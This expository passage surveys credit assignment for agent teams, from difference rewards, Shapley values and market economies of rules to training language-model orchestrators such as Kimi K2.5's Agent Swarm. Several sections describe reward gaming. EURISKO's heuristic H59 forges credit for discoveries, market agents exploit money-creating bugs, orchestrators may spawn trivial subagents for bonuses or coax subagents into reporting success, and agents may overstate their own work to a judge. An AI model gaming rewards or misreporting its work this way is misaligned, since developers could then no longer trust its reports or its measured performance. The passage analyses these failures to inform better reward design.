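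The choice of default action matters too. In *Optimal Reward Functions in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, Wolpert and Tumer ran a similar test with 60 agents and three defaults: staying at home, attending every night, and an imaginary "average" action that spreads one agent's attendance evenly over the week. All three give factored rewards. The average action worked well however many nights each agent had to attend. Staying at home did slightly worse as that number rose, and attending every night did badly unless agents had to attend most nights. However, the average action requires attendance figures for all seven nights.

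The average works well because it approximates the default that removes the most noise. In theory, the best term to subtract is the expected result over all the actions the member might have taken, weighted by how likely it was to take them. But a member given this reward changes its behaviour, which changes the weights.

### COMA and Shapley values

In many tasks, there is no formula for G, and nobody can replay the situation to see what a different action would have led to. COMA, which Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018, deals with this by training a critic to predict the team's return from every member's action. A member's credit for an action is the predicted return minus the average prediction over all the actions that member could have taken, with the others' actions unchanged.

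Suppose a member can choose between three actions with predicted returns of 10, 6 and 2, and its policy chooses them with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The weighted average is 7, so the actions receive credits of 3, −1 and −5. These credits are close to the ideal difference reward, but they depend on the critic's predictions and on a short list of possible actions. A language model's action can be a whole message, and there are too many possible messages to list.

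Difference rewards can also give nothing to useful members who can replace each other. Suppose agents A and B can each find a fact, and agent C needs it from at least one of them to write the correct answer, which is worth 1. If all three do their jobs, removing either A or B alone changes nothing, so both get zero, while C gets 1. If A and B both stop working because they earn nothing, the team fails.

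The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, avoids this by averaging a member's contribution across every order in which the team could assemble. A adds something only if C is already there and B is not, which happens in one of the six possible orders. The same holds for B with A absent, so A and B get 1/6 each and C gets 4/6. Shapley values always add up to the value of the team's result.

Shapley values are not always good incentives. In the shared-resource example, module 1 adds x1(12 − x1) to the total if it comes first and x1(12 − x1 − 2x2) if it comes second. The average, its Shapley value, is x1(12 − x1 − x2), which is the same as the module's own earnings. Paying the modules their Shapley values would therefore lead them back to drawing 4 each, with a total of 32.

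Shapley values also take a lot of computation. A team of ten has 1,024 possible subsets, including the empty one, and an exact calculation needs a value for each. The difference rewards for the same team need only 11 values, one for the full team and one with each member missing.

### Credit in teams of language models

Researchers have only recently applied these ideas to teams of language models. Zhang found four multi-agent methods among 56 core credit-assignment methods published up to July 2026.

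Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, warn that shared rewards can encourage free-riding in such teams. Training rewards an idle agent whenever its partner gets the answer right, so a model can learn to free-ride without disliking effort. The researchers trained pairs in which one agent thinks about a maths problem and the other solves it, and compared the joint result with the result when one agent was absent. The method often improved accuracy, but the gains varied across models and datasets. In a second method, the agents rate themselves and each other, but the correctness of the answer remains the main signal. Giving the ratings more weight would give agents a reason to overstate their own work, much as division managers do.

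*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) introduces SHARP, which trains a planner that gives subtasks to workers with search tools. To calculate a worker's credit, it hides that worker's contribution and checks whether the final answer is still correct. The credit is 1 if the worker turned a wrong answer into a right one, −1 if it did the opposite, and 0 if it made no difference. In one example, a worker found that 92% of the world's Jews in 1931 were Ashkenazi. Without the worker's report, the planner guessed 85%, so the worker's credit was 1.

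SHARP calculates each worker's credit only by removing that worker from the full team, so the credit is a difference reward, even though SHARP's name refers to the Shapley value. The planner's credit is proportional to the average of its workers' credits, with negative ones counted as zero. Every agent also receives a reward for the team's answer and a small one for using tools correctly.

With an 8-billion-parameter model, SHARP scored an average of 32.56 on four sets of research questions. The best alternative, MATPO, which uses a shared reward, scored 30.81, and a single agent trained by reinforcement learning scored 27.89. SHARP's largest gain over MATPO was on MuSiQue, where it scored 50.76 compared with 47.00, but that test had only 200 questions, so the gap amounts to seven or eight of them. On FRAMES, the two scores were almost equal.

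The share of worker calls that helped rose from 11.03% to 12.96%, and the share that did harm fell from 5.48% to 4.40%. More than 80% still made no difference to the answer. Some of these may have been redundant rather than useless, since two workers that find the same fact both get zero credit.

Computing the credits roughly doubled the time for each training batch, from 684 to 1,345 seconds. But the trained team used fewer tokens per question, about 8,300 instead of 9,100, so a system that answers enough questions could offset some of the extra computation used in training.

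### Rerunning the team from one message

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, object to assigning credit to an agent by removing it and seeing how the team's result changes. Removing an agent changes what every later agent reads, often to something they would never normally see. It also measures the value of having the agent there at all, whereas training requires a comparison between the agent's message and others it might have written.

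A method called C3 samples several alternative messages from an agent and, for each one, lets the rest of the team continue to the end several times. A message's credit is its average result minus the average result of the other messages. Suppose an agent writes two plans and a second agent attempts each of them four times. If the first plan leads to three correct answers and the second to one, their averages are 0.75 and 0.25, so their credits are 0.5 and −0.5.

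To check the credits, Chen and colleagues compared C3's rankings of alternative messages with reference rankings based on 16 fresh continuations of each message. C3's rankings, using four continuations, correlated at 0.69 with the reference. Rankings from two sets of 16 continuations correlated only slightly better with each other, at 0.73. The rankings of a critic trained on the same data correlated at 0.29 with the reference, which suggests that predicting a message's value is much harder than testing it.

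They then trained a two-agent team of small, 4-billion-parameter models to solve maths problems. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when each message was limited to 512 tokens.

| Method | Source of credit | MATH500 | CMATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | A critic's predictions | 69.3 | 95.3 | 92.9 |
| MAGRPO | One score for the whole run | 74.5 | 96.1 | 93.4 |
| C3 | Reruns from each message | 82.8 | 96.3 | 93.4 |

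Nearly all of the gain was on MATH500, because the other two tests left little room for improvement. With a limit of 2,048 tokens and a partly different set of tests, the average improvement over the starting model was 2.26 points for C3 and 1.17 for MAPPO. Only one model was trained with each method in that comparison, so the difference could be partly luck.

C3 needed 37% fewer training tokens than MAPPO in the longer setting. Eight independent runs of a two-agent team produce 16 messages, while two plans with four attempts each produce only 10. The saving comes from reusing each plan and may not occur in every team.

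Alternative first messages are much harder to rank reliably in longer chains of agents. Chen and colleagues split the continuations for a chain's first message in half and checked whether both halves ranked the alternatives in the same order. The correlation was 0.64 with two agents, 0.15 with five and 0.01 with ten. Noise about doubled between the shortest and longest chains, but the correlation fell mainly because the choice of first message hardly affected the result in the longest one. The variance in the alternatives' true value fell from 0.077 to 0.003. Reducing the noise to that level would take roughly 65 continuations per alternative instead of four.

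A fixed budget of runs makes this worse. If eight runs are spread over five messages, each message gets fewer than two alternatives, so there is nothing to compare. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) describes agent systems with hundreds of subagents and thousands of steps. Rerunning the team from every message in such a system would take far too much computation.

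C3 also requires a complete record of everything that affects later agents, including tool results, stored memories and decisions about who acts next. This is easy to keep when agents only exchange text about a maths problem. But if an agent has changed a database, restoring the conversation does not restore the database, so the rerun may start from a different state. Zhang's survey of credit assignment proves that, when such facts are hidden, the text alone may not be enough to determine even whether an action helped or did harm.

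## Markets inside a program

Difference rewards and reruns calculate each member's credit from outside the team. A program can instead keep an account for each of its parts and let their activity change the balances. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat built EURISKO to discover new ideas in mathematics, chip design and a naval wargame, and it was an early example of how this can go wrong.

EURISKO's heuristics, or rules of thumb, could create new concepts and new heuristics. Each heuristic had a score of up to 1,000, called Worth, that reflected how useful it had been. Lenat reports in *EURISKO* (1983) that one of the first heuristics the program created, H59, quickly reached 999. At first he could not see why. Monitoring showed that whenever the program made a highly rated conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

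An ordinary safeguard could not reliably stop this, because the heuristics could access all of EURISKO's code, including any safeguards. Lenat eventually put a small part of the code on a protected level that the heuristics could not modify. This dealt with forgery, but not with the harder question of how much credit each real contributor should get. H59 had also paid nothing for its place on the list, whereas rules in the systems that followed had to pay for theirs.

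### The bucket brigade

John Holland's classifier systems are collections of simple rules, each with a condition and an action. In the bucket brigade, which Holland described in 1985, the rules pay one another. In its simplest form, each step works like this:

1. Every rule whose condition fits the current situation makes a bid, such as a tenth of its wealth.
2. The highest bidder acts.
3. It pays its bid to the rule that acted just before it.
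4. It keeps any reward that its action brings from outside.

A rule makes money if it pays less than the next rule pays for the situation it creates. Early rules can therefore earn money from a success many steps later, even though only the last rule receives the reward directly.

The payments travel slowly, however. Suppose the same chain of rules runs repeatedly, each run earns 100, and every rule starts with nothing and bids a tenth of its wealth. After 20 runs, the last rule bids about 88, the fifth from the end about 4, and the tenth from the end less than a thousandth. The tenth from the end needs nearly 100 runs before it bids 50. If another rule takes over an early step in the meantime, the credit may never arrive. Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, note that classifier systems rarely achieved stable chains of more than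 a few rules.

Bids also have to rise along the chain. A rule that bids 50 and is usually followed by one that bids 30 loses 20 each time and eventually runs out of money. People who write such rules by hand tend to give high bids to the rules that should take priority, so a high bidder can come before a low one. Many sensible programs are therefore unstable in this kind of economy.

Another problem is parasitic rules, which, like H59, earn credit by being present when others succeed. In Holland's systems, many rules could be active at once, and they usually shared any reward. If three useful rules share a reward of 100, each gets about 33. If a fourth rule is also active when the reward arrives, each gets 25, even if the fourth did nothing or made success less likely.

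### The Hayek machine

Eric Baum tried to fix these faults with a system named after the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that market prices bring together knowledge scattered among many people. In *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* (1996), Baum described how the price mechanism leads the price of using an agent to estimate the future reward from using it, selects the agent with the highest estimate to act next, and admits a new agent only if it is worth more than its direct competitors.

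In the later version that Baum and Durdanovic tested, each agent is a small program with its own money. Before every auction, each agent simulates its actions on the current state of the world and estimates the value of the result. It bids that estimate, or all its money if it has less. The winner pays the previous winner and becomes the owner of the world. Only the owner can act, collect reward and receive the next winning bid. Unlike the experts in an auction for tokens, the agents keep what they earn.

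Rich agents create mutated copies of themselves, give them starting capital and take about a tenth of their profits. The system removes any agent whose wealth falls below its starting capital. It also charges a small tax on computation, which favours short programs.

Baum's argument rests on two rules. First, property rights are enforced, so everything has an owner and nobody can take it without the owner's consent. An owner can refuse to sell by outbidding everyone else, which costs the owner nothing because the payment goes back to the owner. Second, money is conserved, so a seller receives exactly what the buyer pays.

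Payments between agents then cancel out, so their combined pre-tax profit from a run is the reward from the world minus the first bid, which goes to the world. If no agent trades at a loss, a newcomer can make money only by increasing what the world pays. Agents that trade at a loss eventually go broke. But the agents begin as random code, so the argument applies only to which agents should survive in the long run and does not guarantee that the system will get there.

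### A chain of three agents

Suppose agents A, B and C have to act in turn to earn a reward of 100. A pays the world 30 for the starting position, B pays A 60, and C pays B 90. Their profits are 30, 30 and 10, which add up to 70, the reward minus the first bid.

These prices can change. A rival that does C's job equally well could bid 95 and make a profit of 5. It would not increase the reward, and it could enter only because C had bid less than the position was worth. B would now receive 95, so competition at the end of the chain passes more of the reward back to earlier agents. Transfer prices inside a firm also carry value between stages, but head office or the managers set them.

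Now a useless agent, U, joins the market and can switch on a light that affects nothing. It bids 91 when the light is off, so it buys the world from B. Once the light is on, U stops bidding, and C buys the world for 90 as before.

| Agent | Pays | Buyer or world pays it | Profit if money is conserved | Profit if sellers get 5 extra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 60 | 30 | 35 |
| B | 60 | 91 | 31 | 36 |
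| U | 91 | 90 | −1 | 4 |
| C | 90 | 100 | 10 | 10 |

When money is conserved, U loses 1 per run and eventually goes broke. In the last column, a programming error creates money by giving every seller 5 more than the buyer paid. U now makes a profit of 4, so it survives and can produce copies of itself. If enough such agents join the chain, their pointless sales can use up the run's limit on actions before C gets a turn, and the reward disappears.

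Money can also leave the market. A tax of 34 per turn would take 102 from the original three agents, more than the reward, so no set of prices could keep them all solvent.

Baum and Durdanovic found that whenever their system could create money, through outside funds for new agents or bugs in the code, the agents exploited that source and stopped cooperating on the task. When the tax was too high, the economy collapsed to essentially random agents.

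They also broke the property rule by choosing each winner at random, with probabilities proportional to the bids. If an owner bids 90 to keep the world and its only rival bids 10, the rival gets the world one time in ten, and when it does, the owner receives only 10.

### Blocks World

The main test was a puzzle with four stacks of coloured blocks. The system has to copy the first stack's pattern of colours onto the second, moving one block at a time and using the other two stacks for storage. It earns a reward only if it declares that it has finished and the copy is correct. Baum and Durdanovic trained the system on small puzzles and moved to larger ones as it improved.

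In the best run, the program solved almost 90% of puzzles with a template of 200 blocks in three colours. Hundreds of agents acted in sequence, and the reward came only at the end. Some agents cleared wrong blocks from the second stack, about 1,000 competed to add correct ones, and others declared the puzzle finished. Training took about a week on a computer from the late 1990s.

These agents had a hand-written function that counted how many blocks were already correct. Without it, the system could solve puzzles with about 50 blocks. On an easier version of the puzzle, Baum and Durdanovic's neural network could solve eight blocks with the function and four without it, so the function alone does not explain why the economy did better.

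The random auction is better evidence that property mattered, because it changed only how the system chose the winner. In those runs, the system never solved puzzles of more than six blocks, even with the counting function.

The economy did less well on other puzzles. On Rush Hour, a game about moving cars out of a jam, its best run solved nine of the 40 original puzzles at once. A market can reward a useful agent only after some other process has produced it, and here that process was random mutation. On Rubik's cube, the economy improved for a few days and then stopped, because the next useful sequence of moves needed more code than mutation was likely to find.

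### Second-price auctions among learned policies

Hayek's agents evolved through mutation. *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2020) instead gave each agent a fixed action and trained a neural network to choose its bids. It also used a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. If winning is worth 50 to an agent, it can do no better than bid 50, because a lower bid could lose a profitable auction and a higher one could win at a loss.

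An agent can sell the situation it creates, so its profit from winning is

r + γ × (highest bid at the next step) − (second-highest bid now)

Here r is the immediate reward and γ is the discount factor. Chang and colleagues prove that the agents are in equilibrium when each bids the true long-term value of its action, assuming the best available agent acts at every later step. The highest bidder is then the best agent to act, so the whole system behaves optimally.

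The proof assumes that the agents know these values. If each agent's value were fixed in advance, honest bidding would be best whatever the others did. But in the market, an agent's value depends on later bids, so the guarantee is weaker.

A second-price auction can also break conservation of money. If the top bids are 80 and 50, the buyer pays 50 but the seller receives 80, so the auction creates 30. The buyer could bid 200 and still pay 50, which would make the seller's work look far more valuable than it is. Chang and colleagues call the result a market bubble. They address it by giving every action at least two identical agents, or clones. At the equilibrium where agents bid honestly, the top two bids are then equal, so the buyer pays what the seller receives.

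Clones also help with thin markets, in which too few agents compete. Suppose winning is worth 1 to the first agent and 2 to the second, but the first bids 100 and the second bids 0. The first wins, pays the second's bid of 0 and gains 1. The second would have to pay 100 to win, so it has no reason to change its bid. These bids are also an equilibrium, so the worse agent acts every time.

In one experiment, agents had to move along a line of positions to reach a reward of 0.8 at the far end. Chang and colleagues compared three payment rules:

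| Rule | Buyer pays | Seller receives |
|---|---|---|
| Bucket brigade | Highest bid | Highest bid |
| Plain second-price | Second-highest bid | Highest bid |
| Credit-conserving | Second-highest bid | Second-highest bid |

None of the systems without clones found the best route. Under the two rules that conserve money, their bids fell close to zero, so little credit reached the start of the line. Under the plain second-price rule, bids for moves away from the goal exceeded bids for moves towards it, even with clones. The networks drew their bids at random from a learned range, so two clones seldom bid the same amount. The system that used the credit-conserving rule with clones learned fastest.

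The same design worked on somewhat harder tasks. In one, the agents chose among skills that Chang and colleagues had trained in advance, for opening a door and reaching a green or a blue goal. When the reward moved from the green goal to the blue one, the market adapted much faster than a single policy choosing among the same skills, though this comparison used only three runs per method. In another task, agents rotated and shifted images of handwritten digits until a fixed classifier could recognize them, and earned an average reward of 0.933 out of 1.

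Learning what to bid remains difficult in these experiments. Losing agents earn zero, so an agent that never wins can't learn what winning would be worth. In their simplest test, Chang and colleagues left randomly chosen agents out of each round to give the others a chance to win. In longer tasks, an early agent also has to learn from later agents' bids while those bids are still changing.

### Auctions among language-model agents

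*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) applies the bucket brigade to language-model agents. All the agents use the same model, whose parameters stay fixed, and differ only in their prompts. Each agent has one prompt for deciding whether to wake up in the current situation and another for how to act. The agents that wake up bid, and the highest bidder pays the previous winner and acts.

Between tasks, agents pay rent and the system removes bankrupt ones. It then creates new agents by varying the prompts of rich ones or trying to correct the prompts of failed ones. After training, the system still uses bids to choose which agents act, but it transfers no money.

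On a set of maths problems, a population of agents limited to short answers improved from 15.9% to 57.0% in its best run. The average across runs was 43.9%, below the 51.9% scored by a single agent using the same model without that limit.

The results for financial research were better. Each agent in the economy had one of four tools, while the single agent had all four.

| System | Average score | Best run |
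|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 45.0% | 45.0% |
| Full economy | 52.5% | 65.0% |
| Without the auction | 48.0% | 58.5% |
| Without variants of rich agents | 33.5% | 60.0% |
| Without corrections of failed agents | 26.0% | 40.0% |

Removing the auction lowered the average by 4.5 points, while removing either way of creating agents lowered it by at least 19. Most of the benefit in this test therefore seems to come from improving the prompts. Wealth still matters to that process because it determines which agents the system copies or replaces.

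Qi and colleagues give each agent a fixed bid instead of letting it learn one. The first time a new agent wakes up, it bids slightly more than its highest competitor, which guarantees it one trial, and it keeps that bid permanently. This rule worked better than letting the language model choose bids or setting them in proportion to wealth. Agents that bid too much go broke, and newcomers displace those that bid too little. Qi and colleagues prove that the highest surviving bid ends up close to the true value if the same situation keeps recurring, good newcomers keep appearing and payoffs are stable. Stable payoffs are a strong assumption, because each agent's income depends on the next agent's bid and the population keeps changing.

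Bankruptcy is also a weak defence against collusion. Payments within a cartel cancel out, so the cartel can survive if it makes money as a group. In the three-agent example, C's profit of 10 could cover U's loss of 1 as long as the two pooled their wealth. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that such a cartel could survive or even become a monopoly. But they tested only whether one agent with every tool would take over the financial research task. It multiplied briefly, then shrank back to a single agent while the specialists continued to spread.

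Bidding also takes computation. Hayek's agents had to simulate their programs before bidding, and Qi and colleagues use the language model to check whether each agent should wake up. With 20 agents and 10 steps, choosing 10 actions takes 200 checks. *Incentive Engineering*, an earlier proposal for auctioning processor time, does not recommend its more computationally demanding methods for small pieces of software, and suggests that larger ones might use conventional methods to manage their internal resources.

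## Kimi K2.5: training an orchestrator to direct subagents

A system can let one trained agent assign the work instead of holding an auction. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released such a system, Agent Swarm, with its language model Kimi K2.5 in January 2026. An orchestrator splits a task into parts and delegates them to subagents, which can work in parallel. Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K2.5*, gives limits of 100 subagents and 1,500 tool calls.

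The orchestrator has two tools for directing subagents. One creates a subagent with a name and a prompt that describes its role, such as checking facts. The other sends a subagent a task. The subagent works on it separately, using tools such as web search, and returns a single message. Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* gives the example of finding the leading creators in 100 YouTube niches. Each niche can go to a different subagent, and the orchestrator only has to read their short reports.

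### Freezing the subagents

Suppose the orchestrator asks three subagents for facts and the final answer is wrong. The orchestrator may have split the task badly or misread a good report, or one subagent may have searched badly. The model's technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), adds that a correct answer does not show that every subagent did its job well.

Moonshot AI avoided this problem by using each run's success or failure to train only the orchestrator. The subagents run on fixed, earlier versions of the model, and training treats their messages as part of the orchestrator's environment, like search results. This also makes training more stable. Unlike HIRO's worker, a subagent changes only when the developers replace it. Moonshot AI started with small subagents to save computation and later replaced them with larger ones.

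Freezing the subagents solves only part of the credit problem, because the orchestrator can make many decisions in one run, and they all share one result. Zhang points out that a successful run also doesn't show whether the orchestrator would have succeeded without delegating. Moonshot AI's training method compares several runs of the same task, which gives a rough answer, but only while some runs delegate and others don't.

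The main drawback of freezing the subagents is that they don't improve. If a subagent tends to leave important details out of its reports, the orchestrator can only learn to work around this, perhaps by giving more precise instructions. Freezing HIRO's worker had the same drawback on the harder navigation tasks. The orchestrator may also learn habits that suit only the subagents it trained with.

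### Paying the orchestrator to delegate

Moonshot AI calls its training method Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning, or PARL. The orchestrator's reward is

r = r_perf + λ₁r_parallel + λ₂r_finish

Here r_perf measures how well the system did the task, r_parallel rewards the creation of subagents, and r_finish is the rate at which subagents finish their subtasks. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ weight the two auxiliary terms.

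The first auxiliary term is meant to prevent *serial collapse*, in which the orchestrator does everything itself. An untrained orchestrator delegates badly, so it may score higher by working alone. Training then makes delegation rarer, which gives the orchestrator fewer chances to get better at it. Routing collapse reinforces itself in the same way.

A bonus for creating subagents keeps the orchestrator practising, but it invites *spurious parallelism*, in which the orchestrator creates many subagents without dividing the task in any useful way. The finish term is meant to counter this. Suppose r_parallel is the fraction of the 100 available subagents that the orchestrator uses, and that four strategies have these values early in training:

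| Strategy | r_perf | r_parallel | r_finish | Reward if λ₁ = 0.2, λ₂ = 0 | Reward if λ₁ = λ₂ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work alone | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Give 40 subagents sensible subtasks | 0.35 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Give 100 subagents vague subtasks | 0.30 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Give 100 subagents trivial subtasks | 0.30 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

Without either bonus, working alone earns the most reward. The bonus for creating subagents makes sensible delegation earn more than working alone, but using all 100 subagents earns even more. Adding the finish term makes sensible subtasks earn more than vague ones, but trivial subtasks, such as looking up today's date 100 times, then earn the most.

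The finish term could therefore reward the wrong thing, much as Wells Fargo's deposit requirement led bankers to move customers' money into unwanted accounts. It could also discourage the orchestrator from assigning difficult subtasks that are worth trying but will probably fail. These risks depend largely on how the system decides that a subtask is finished, which Moonshot AI does not explain. If the system relies on a subagent's own report, the orchestrator could learn to write instructions that make subagents more likely to report success.

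Zhang describes r_parallel differently, as a reward for real speedup over working in sequence. That would be harder to exploit, because pointless subagents don't make the work faster. But the technical report calls it an "instantiation reward" and says it encourages creating subagents.

As a final safeguard, Moonshot AI reduces both weights to zero over the course of training (annealing). The orchestrator is then rewarded only for the quality of the result, not for creating trivial subtasks. In the example, practice might by then have raised the score for sensible delegation from 0.35 to 0.70, above the 0.40 for working alone. If the bonuses disappear while that score is still 0.35, the orchestrator will go back to working alone. Zhang lists this as a known risk and found no principled method for deciding when to reduce the weights.

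### Critical steps

Moonshot AI also limits how long a run can take, using a measure called *critical steps*. It divides a run into stages. In each stage, the orchestrator acts and may start a group of subagents that run in parallel. The stage lasts as long as its slowest subagent, so

critical steps = Σ (orchestrator's steps + slowest subagent's steps), summed over all stages

Suppose the orchestrator takes one step to delegate three subtasks and another to write the answer, and the subagents take 10, 12 and 30 steps. The run has 2 + 30 = 32 critical steps.

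| Division of the work | Critical steps | Total steps |
|---|---|---|
| Subagents take 10, 12 and 30 steps | 32 | 54 |
| The longest subtask becomes two of 15 steps | 17 | 54 |
| As above, plus 50 useless subagents that take 5 steps each | 17 | 304 |

Splitting the 12-step subtask instead would not shorten the run, which would still wait for the 30-step one. If the limit were 20 critical steps, the orchestrator would have to find the subtask that was delaying the run. Moonshot AI also chose training tasks that a single agent would struggle to finish within its limits, such as downloading many files or reading many long documents. The prompts did not tell the orchestrator to work in parallel.

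The last row shows a weakness of the measure. Useless subagents don't reduce the number of critical steps, so adding them isn't rewarded, but it isn't penalized either. Once annealing is complete, the orchestrator could keep creating too many subagents because nothing in the PARL formula discourages this. The user pays for the extra work, and Moonshot AI says a swarm task uses several times as many credits as an ordinary agent task.

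### What Moonshot AI reported

The technical report compares the swarm with a single Kimi K2.5 agent on three sets of tasks. In BrowseComp, the agents look for facts that are hard to find online, and in WideSearch they collect many pieces of information. The third set is the company's own test.

| Test | Single agent | Agent Swarm |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch | 72.7 | 79.0 |
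| In-house test | 41.6 | 58.3 |

The gain on BrowseComp is less impressive than it looks because the single agent automatically failed any question whose history outgrew the amount of text it could process. When it could discard its history and continue, its score rose to 74.9, only 3.5 points below the swarm's. Moonshot AI designed the in-house tasks to reward splitting up the work, so the large gain on them is unsurprising.

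The swarm also reached a given level of accuracy on WideSearch 3 to 4.5 times as fast as the single agent, and saved the most time at the highest level. The technical report gives these figures as execution time, while Moonshot AI's launch post gives the same range as a reduction in critical steps. The two measures would agree closely only if steps took about the same time in both systems.

These comparisons can't show how much PARL contributed. Accuracy and parallelism both rose during training, but Moonshot AI did not publish a comparison with an untrained orchestrator that had the same tools, or with versions that lacked one of the reward terms. It also did not publish the reward weights or the annealing schedule. Zhang thinks the published details are not enough to reproduce the training.

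Moonshot AI's help page *Agent Swarm* says that Kimi K2.6 raised the limits to 300 subagents and more than 4,000 tool calls in April 2026, and that the swarm now runs on Kimi K3. It also says that the swarm raised accuracy on BrowseComp from 15.9% to 33.3%. These scores are far below those in the technical report, and the page does not explain the difference. Zhang notes that researchers know little about how well an orchestrator trained with a team of one size can manage a larger team.

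### Training the whole team

*Multi-Agent Deep Research* (Hong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) trained a main agent and a subagent together, each with its own language model. The main agent's reward depends on whether the final answer is correct and in a valid format. The subagent's reward combines the format of its report, the correctness of the main agent's answer, and another language model's rating of how well the subagent did its subtask.

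This brings back the credit problem that freezing avoids. Suppose the last two parts of the subagent's reward each have a weight of 0.5, ignoring the part for format. A good search rated 0.8 earns 0.4 if the main agent gets the answer wrong, while a poor search rated 0.2 earns 0.6 if the main agent gets it right anyway. Giving the rating more weight would correct this, but would also make training more likely to produce reports that merely impress the judge.

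The uneven number of calls is a separate problem. The main agent might call the subagent twice in one run and ten times in the next, so the two models receive different and changing amounts of training data, which makes training unstable. The method, M-GRPO, keeps eight subagent records from every run. It adds random copies if there were fewer than eight calls and drops records at random if there were more. This keeps the batches the same size, but a call counts for more if it comes from a run with few calls.

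Hong and colleagues found that M-GRPO consistently beat both a single agent and a team with a frozen subagent on three tests, including web research. This is direct evidence that freezing the subagent can limit performance. But their experiments used only one main agent and one type of subagent. Joint training may be much harder with 100 subagents created on demand.

*Dr. MAS* (2026) identifies another source of instability. Like M-GRPO, it builds on a method that compares each attempt's reward with the average for a group of attempts. If different agents share one average, training can encourage an agent's worse attempts or discourage its better ones. Suppose the orchestrator's two attempts earn 0 and 1, while a subagent's earn 0.8 and 1. The average of all four is 0.7, so training encourages the subagent's worse attempt. If that attempt were compared with the subagent's own average of 0.9,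 training would discourage it.

In the experiments, training with a shared average and a shared measure of spread was unstable and improved slowly. Giving each agent its own average or its own measure of spread helped, and doing both gave the most stable training and the best final performance. On the AIME 2024 maths problems, a team that shared one language model scored 54.8 with *Dr. MAS* and 50.0 with a rival method, Stronger-MAS.

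### Rewards that training can exploit

PARL's terms are two of many that developers have added to team rewards. Zhang lists five ways in which such rewards go wrong:

| What earns a reward | What training may produce | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Running subagents in parallel | Subagents that do nothing useful | Reward finished subtasks and count critical steps |
| The team's result | Members that contribute little | Give each member separate credit |
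| Individual messages | Longer or more frequent messages | Reward messages that settle a question |
| Successful tool calls | Many redundant calls | Reward calls only if the task succeeds |
| Approval by a language model | A judge and an agent that drift together | Train the judge against formal checks |

Each extra reward term gives the model more feedback during training, but also something new to exploit. In PARL, only r_perf measures what the user wants. Zhang noticed that reported improvements tended to be smaller for methods with many reward terms than for methods with few, but treats this as a hypothesis because the studies used different tests and baselines.

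Training an orchestrator on a shared reward can also lead it to send nearly all the work to one subagent that is only slightly better than the others. Zhang found no general remedy for this. None of the methods in the survey explicitly trained the decision to stop, although another round of delegation costs money and may add nothing. They mostly stopped at a fixed limit or when an outside check found the right answer.

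### When does an orchestrator help?

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compares a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, agents work in parallel without communicating. In a centralised team, an orchestrator divides the work and monitors progress. In a decentralised team, agents debate with each other. A hybrid team has an orchestrator and also lets agents communicate directly.

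One of its measures is task-level error amplification, the team's error rate divided by a single agent's. If a single agent gets 20% of tasks wrong and a team gets 30% wrong, the factor is 1.5. A factor below 1 means the team makes fewer errors. A second, trace-level factor estimates how much extra computation coordination failures cause.

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) quotes this work's amplification factors as 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centralised ones. These are unlikely to be ratios of error rates, because a team can't fail on more than 100% of tasks, so a factor of 17.2 would require the single agent to fail on less than 6%. The figures still suggest that an orchestrator prevents much of the damage that occurs when nobody checks the agents' work.

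*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* explains the difference with a simple model. Suppose ten agents each handle one subtask, each makes an error 5% of the time, and one uncorrected error ruins the result. If the errors are independent, the team fails 1 − 0.95¹⁰ of the time, or about 40%. If an orchestrator catches three quarters of the errors, the failure rate falls to about 12%. A single agent that handled all ten subtasks with the same error rate would also fail about 40% of the time, so the model doesn't show that a single agent would do better. The model also assumes that the orchestrator is equally likely to catch an error in any subtask.

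*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well different language models act as orchestrators, using 400 examples of eight kinds of task. The orchestrator could not use tools or answer questions itself, and it could not see some of the material. It had to create subagents, choose a model for each from a fixed list and combine their results. The table shows some of the scores; higher is better.

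| Task | Claude Haiku 4.5 alone | Claude Haiku 4.5 as orchestrator | Kimi K2.5 as orchestrator | GPT-5.4 as orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 31.6 | 44.0 | 57.1 | 83.0 |
| Downloading files | 40.1 | 34.3 | 36.5 | 87.8 |
| Understanding many texts | 16.1 | 40.4 | 22.5 | 48.8 |
| Reviewing research papers | 65.4 | 78.2 | 76.5 | 77.2 |
| Diagnosing system failures | 3.2 | 2.0 | 8.8 | 10.0 |
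| Treasure hunt game | 0.5 | 6.0 | 8.3 | 10.3 |
| Writing long texts | 26.2 | 40.5 | 40.7 | 48.2 |
| Wide web search | 7.0 | 19.1 | 12.1 | 38.7 |
| Average | 23.8 | 33.1 | 32.8 | 50.5 |

Gao and colleagues tested only one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, both alone and as an orchestrator. Orchestration raised its score on six kinds of task and lowered it on two. Some of the improvement may come from the other models it could use as subagents. With GPT-5.4 instead of Haiku as the orchestrator and the same list of subagents, the average score was more than 17 points higher, so performance depends heavily on the quality of the orchestrator.

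Kimi K2.5 did relatively well at diagnosing failures and at the treasure hunt, both of which test delegation. It did poorly at wide search, scoring 12.1, although Moonshot AI had trained it for that kind of task. This score isn't directly comparable with the 79.0 in the technical report, because the rules and subagents were different, but it fits the concern that an orchestrator trained with one set of frozen subagents may not manage others as well.

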